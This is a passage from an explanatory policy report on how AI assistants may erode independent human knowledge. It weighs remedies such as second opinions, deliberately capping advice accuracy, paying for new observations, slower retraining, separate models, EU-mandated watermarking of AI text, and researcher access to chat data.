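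The procedure does better because people are reluctant to change their minds. When the AI correctly contradicted people who received its advice, they adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time, while an independent second person chose the right answer 71 percent of the time. But when the AI wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own right answer 80 percent of the time, while the second person chose it 47 percent of the time.

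As a result, the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. Given these figures, the advantage would disappear if an uncorrected AI error did about three times as much harm as a rejected right answer, which is plausible in drug safety.

The second person is useful only if she makes different mistakes from the AI. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* reaches the same conclusion for photographs of the back of the eye. The second person's skill matters too. Compared with how they did with AI advice, the least accurate third of people in Berger and colleagues' data did 17 points better when one of the most accurate people broke the tie, but about one point worse when another of the least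 accurate did.

A second opinion was necessary in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. Less human work elsewhere can offset these extra reviews. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes two evaluations in which an AI replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each scan. The number of disputed scans that needed further review rose by 38 percent in the first evaluation and 11 percent in the second, but total human readings in the second fell by 41 percent.

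### Where an answer comes from

An expert reviewing a case also needs to know whether the opinions share a source. Lu and colleagues recommend that platforms show when they do, so that readers can tell independent judgments from repeated responses to the same AI.

If ten web pages support a claim but eight of them repeat one AI answer, a reader should count three sources. An assistant asked whether a drug causes a certain symptom could say, "Four pages report no known link, but all four repeat the drug's label, and no study has tested for one." A doctor who had seen the symptom in a patient taking the drug would then know that the observation might be new.

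Some evidence suggests that showing sources helps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025, separate from the work on correlated errors) in which answers with a list of sources were associated with less overreliance and more confidence in people's own answers. But a list of links doesn't show how many are independent. The AI's explanations in that experiment also left out how the sources supported its answers.

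Users may not check sources if it takes too much effort. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone. Users could quickly read a count of independent sources, but the assistant would have to work out which sources are independent, and pages that paraphrase AI answers are seldom labeled as such.

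### Asking users what they have seen

In the last design, the assistant collects evidence by asking follow-up questions, such as which drugs a patient with sudden sight loss takes, and pooling the replies. This could produce evidence that a doctor would not otherwise have gathered, whereas recording her first judgment captures only what she already thinks.

The questions should be open-ended. A question like "Is the patient taking semaglutide?" could plant a suspicion, and it would miss the next drug to cause the same problem. The system should also store doctors' replies verbatim, because an AI's summary may lose or distort some of them. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI had only one physician's view to combine with its own, yet it left out the joint analysis in 10 percent of the cases where the physician had answered first.

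Asking every user for their own judgment would waste a lot of time. If doctors had spent 20 seconds replying for each of the 30 million questions and consultations that OpenEvidence received in a month, they would have spent about 167,000 hours in total. Asking in one case in a thousand would cut that to about 167 hours, but the assistant would need a good rule for choosing those cases.

Extra questions can also drive users away. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) compared three versions of a chatbot to test whether it could reduce people's biases. When using the chatbot was optional, 83 percent of participants finished attentively. When they had to send it at least one message per question, 70 percent did, and when it also encouraged them to reflect instead of giving answers, 65 percent did. Participants took nearly ten minutes with the two compulsory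 versions and just over seven with the optional one. Doctors asked to report an observation might be more patient because they would still get an answer, especially if they also learned how many colleagues had seen the same thing.

But that number could influence what they report. A doctor who learns that 40 colleagues suspect a drug may be more likely to blame it for her own patient's symptoms, and her report would then partly repeat theirs. The assistant should ask for her observations before showing her the count.

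## Rules for accuracy, retraining and variety

An assistant that asks doctors for their own observations takes up their time, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose answering each request takes a doctor effort worth 1 and improves other doctors' decisions by 3 in total. If a provider serves 30 percent of doctors, its customers gain only about 0.9 in return for effort worth 1. A rival that asked nothing would win them over, even though doctors as a whole would be better off with the questions.

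Users face the same problem. The Stone Center gives the example of an engineer who diagnoses a rare bug. She benefits from fixing her own system, but publishing a write-up would mostly help strangers. The market will probably supply too little independent knowledge as a result, and so far few rules make up for the shortfall.

| Measure | In place by December 2026 | Proposed or possible |
|---|---|---|
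| Limit the accuracy of personal advice | No known rule | A temporary halt, then a permanent cap |
| Pay people to learn and publish | Licensing deals, mostly for existing text | Payment for new observations |
| Slow down retraining | Providers choose their own pace | Slower updating |
| Separate models by subject or community | Some specialist assistants | Local models as a general design |
| Mark AI-generated text | EU law | Detectors that all developers can use |
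| Make providers' errors more varied | No known rule | Published tests of shared errors |
| Open chat data to researchers | Voluntary pilots | A legal right of access |

### Making advice less accurate on purpose

In the most drastic proposal, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could add random noise to an AI's personal recommendations ("garbling"). In their model of knowledge collapse, good personal advice discourages the effort that also produces general knowledge. With garbling, users would know the advice was less reliable, so they would have more reason to find things out for themselves.

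In the first phase of the policy, the regulator suppresses personal recommendations completely so that people go back to learning and the stock of general knowledge recovers. Once the stock is safely above the tipping point, the regulator allows recommendations again but permanently caps their accuracy at the level that gives the highest long-run welfare. The regulator adds noise only if the AI is more accurate than the cap.

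Acemoglu and colleagues prove that no other policy with an eventually constant level of noise does better in the long run. They assume that the elasticity of effort is above 4 and that the stock starts high enough to recover if the AI disappears. They also rank policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so losses during a halt don't affect the ranking, however large they are.

The next table applies the policy to the earlier example with an elasticity of 5 and an initial stock of 5. The AI raises the chance that a doctor judges her own patient correctly from 68 to 78 percent. The best cap would hold that figure at about 72 percent. The entries show how often she gets both the patient and the general facts right, without subtracting anything for her effort.

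| Policy | First period | Ten periods later | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 76% | 60% | 0% |
| Permanent cap | 70% | 68% | 68% |
| No AI advice | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| No limit, but payment restores effort | 76% | 76% | 76% |

With the cap, the first doctors make six fewer correct decisions in every hundred. Doctors do worse with it for four periods and better from the fifth onwards. Each period in the model has new people, so the cap harms some people to help others. A hospital would find it hard to explain to a patient why it deliberately gave her doctor worse advice for the sake of future patients, especially as nobody has measured the elasticity that determines whether those patients are in danger.

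The halt is easier to do without. In the example, the tipping point under the cap is a stock of about 0.013. The stock would take nearly 800 periods to fall to that level even if people added nothing to it, and a regulator who acted sooner could introduce the cap without a halt. According to the paper, this first phase is unnecessary if the stock is high enough, although the Stone Center's summary presents both phases as generally necessary.

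Users could also get round a cap. In the example, the AI's own error has a variance of 2, and the regulator has to add noise with a variance of about 4.7 to bring the total to 6.7. A doctor who consulted two capped assistants with the same model but independent noise could average their answers and reduce the variance to 4.3, below the 6.7 that the cap requires. She could also get full accuracy from a foreign provider that ignored the rule or from an open model on her own computer.

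A regulator who could enforce a cap would still not know where to set it. In the example, one percentage point of accuracy on a doctor's own patients makes the difference between a small surviving stock of general knowledge and eventual collapse. The critical level depends on the elasticity, the size of the community and how well it pools what it learns, all of which vary between professions. The regulator would also have to garble only the personal part of an answer, because general knowledge encourages effort. But an answer can contain both, as when it explains how a drug can damage the optic nerve and then recommends stopping it for one patient.

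The cap is still an academic proposal that no government seems to have taken up. The Stone Center promoted it to policymakers in July 2026 as one possible option, and said that other ways of reducing reliance on AI might also work.

### Paying people to learn and publish

Paying people for effort deals with the same problem without making anyone's advice worse. In the example, the AI reduces a doctor's private reward for effort by 36 percent. A payment that raised the remaining reward by 57 percent would restore her old effort, and she would keep the better advice (last row of the table). Smaller payments would also help, because the high elasticity that makes collapse possible also makes people respond strongly to payment. A 10 percent increase in the reward would raise effort by 61 percent at any given stock, enough to keep the long-run stock at about 1.6 instead of zero.

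A funder can see what someone publishes but not how hard she tried to learn, and an assistant can write publishable text without her learning anything. Paying by the paper or page would therefore reward repetition. A funder would do better to pay for things that others can check, such as a documented case with a date and a patient record, or a software fault that another programmer can reproduce.

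This need not cost much. By the earlier estimate, programmers asked roughly 16,000 advanced questions on Stack Overflow in November 2022. Paying $50 each for that many new, verified findings a month would cost about $10 million a year, plus the cost of checking them and rejecting fakes. Paying only for servers would probably achieve less, since programmers left mainly because assistants answered faster. The Stone Center says that public forums, professional networks and open repositories protect collective knowledge, but it doesn't propose how to fund them.

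AI companies already pay for some text. OpenEvidence has an agreement with the JAMA journals, and The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, describes a settlement in which content owners accepted a payout from Anthropic. Such payments go to the owners of finished work, who may not have made the observations in it. They encourage new observations only if authors expect further payments and receive a share. Licences could do more for the public record if the price depended on how much new evidence a collection contained, but buyers and sellers would have to agree on how to measure that.

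### Slower retraining and separate models

The network model suggests that an AI which updates slowly is safer when its developer doesn't know who listens to whom. But a rule to retrain real assistants less often would leave much of the problem unsolved, because an assistant that searches the web can repeat this morning's opinions even if its developer trained it a year ago. A rule that also slowed down searching would delay drug warnings, which could hurt patients.

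A better rule would have an assistant use new observations, such as case reports and safety notices, at once and take in general opinion more slowly. The danger in the model comes from beliefs that conversation and earlier AI answers have already shaped, whereas new observations bring in outside evidence. The theorem does not directly support this rule, because nobody in the model receives new evidence after the start. Slower retraining would save developers money, but a provider might lose customers if its rivals looked more up to date, so a voluntary slowdown is unlikely to last.

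The theory more strongly supports separate models for different subjects. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that local designs give up breadth and scale but preserve specialised knowledge. Specialist assistants such as OpenEvidence already exist for commercial reasons. In the theory, a single large model with separate weights for each subject would have the same advantage, and it would avoid much of the cost of building and maintaining many models.

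Separate models for different communities are riskier, because each model may teach its community only what its members already believe. Suppose the city and rural doctors from the earlier example consult separate models on the same question, and each model trains only on its own group. With a reliance of 0.5 and r = 0.5, the two groups would eventually reach the same consensus as without AI, but their disagreement would take almost eight rounds to halve instead of one and a half. In a real dispute about a drug, that delay could harm patients.

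A local model therefore needs to show its users what other groups have found, and other groups need to be able to read its answers. Acemoglu and colleagues leave designs that combine local and global models to future research, along with the question of how people would choose between them.

### Marks on AI-generated text

Marking is the only measure in the first table that a law directly requires. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that a machine can recognise it. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). That period has ended, as iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on the day, so the duty now covers older systems too. Tools that only help with standard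 editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied are exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies get some relief.

Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must also give it a label that readers can see, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. According to iMagazine, this exemption removes only the visible label, and the provider must still add the hidden mark.

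A voluntary code sets out how companies can comply. By 18 November it had 266 signatories, 103 of them for the section on providers, and the European Commission (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. In August, City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no ‘silver bullet’* reported that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major maker of language models not to sign. Companies that have not signed must still obey the law and show national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

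The code requires a watermark only in free-form text of more than 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields. That is roughly 150 words, so a doctor's note of "no known link" in a patient's chart could come straight from an assistant and carry no watermark.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method. A language model can often choose between several equally good next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. Each choice looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether a long run of choices matches the key and estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write the text.

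Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objects strongly to watermarking, and other critics argue that any influence on word choice must make text worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. The evidence supports her. Google tested its own watermark on almost 20 million responses, and users rated marked answers as highly as unmarked ones, according to the think tank CEPA.

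Watermarks work less well for cleaning training data. Anthropic says its watermark will probably survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. The watermark is also sparse in code and factual passages, where few words are interchangeable, and these passages matter most for a record of evidence.

A developer would also need every provider's detector, because each key works only on that provider's text. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, news media and independent researchers, and for some businesses that must check their own Claude output. Rival developers who want to filter their training data are not among the groups listed.

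Suppose a third of new pages contain AI text and a developer can detect half of them. Removing those would still leave AI text in a fifth of the remaining pages. If shared detectors caught 90 percent of the pages with AI text, that proportion would fall to about 5 percent.

Even a perfect detector would be a poor guide to which pages contain new evidence, especially when authors use AI to translate their work. If a doctor writes up an unusual case in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every word, so the whole report carries the mark. CEPA cites a British Council estimate that about four people use English as a second or later language for every native speaker. A developer who discarded all marked text would lose much of what these people had seen for themselves.

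Marks would be more useful for counting sources than for deleting pages. If 40 marked pages make the same claim and describe no separate observations, a developer could count them as one source and still keep any page that reports a new case. But the watermark doesn't identify the conversation a text came from, so it can't show whether two pages repeat the same answer. Logs of a provider's past answers might show this, though the provider would have to store more of what people ask and receive. The first draft of the code required such logs where necessary, but Freshfields notes that the final version makes them optional.

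### Competition and access to chat data

More providers would add little variety if their models kept making the same mistakes. Three equally accurate assistants with an error correlation of 0.2 would be worth 2.1 independent opinions. No number of assistants could provide that many at the correlation of 0.56 measured for leading models. A competition authority that cared about public knowledge would therefore have to consider how the models' errors overlap as well as how many companies there are.

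The authority could start by asking providers to publish their models' answers to a common set of questions, which would let a hospital choose a second assistant that tends to catch the first one's errors. Providers might then train their models to do well on those questions, so the authority would have to replace the questions regularly. It would also have to check accuracy, because a provider could make its model's errors more distinctive by letting the model make more of them. The network model can't inform these rules because it doesn't include competing global AIs.

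Competition between providers also makes new evidence in chats harder to find. Suppose three providers have equal shares of the market, and three doctors each tell an assistant about a patient on the same drug who has lost sight in one eye. The chance that all three doctors used the same assistant is one in nine. Otherwise, no provider would see the whole cluster, even if each searched its own chats carefully.

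Voluntary studies such as Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers cannot solve this, because each covers only one company's users. An independent body with a legal right to search anonymised chats from every provider could count such cases across the market. It would also ease the conflict between privacy and early warning, because it could search for groups as small as three and ask the doctors' permission to follow up, but publish figures only for larger groups. Doctors would have to trust it with their patients' details, and researchers with their unpublished findings, so it would need to publish a record of every search and strictly limit who could read the chats.
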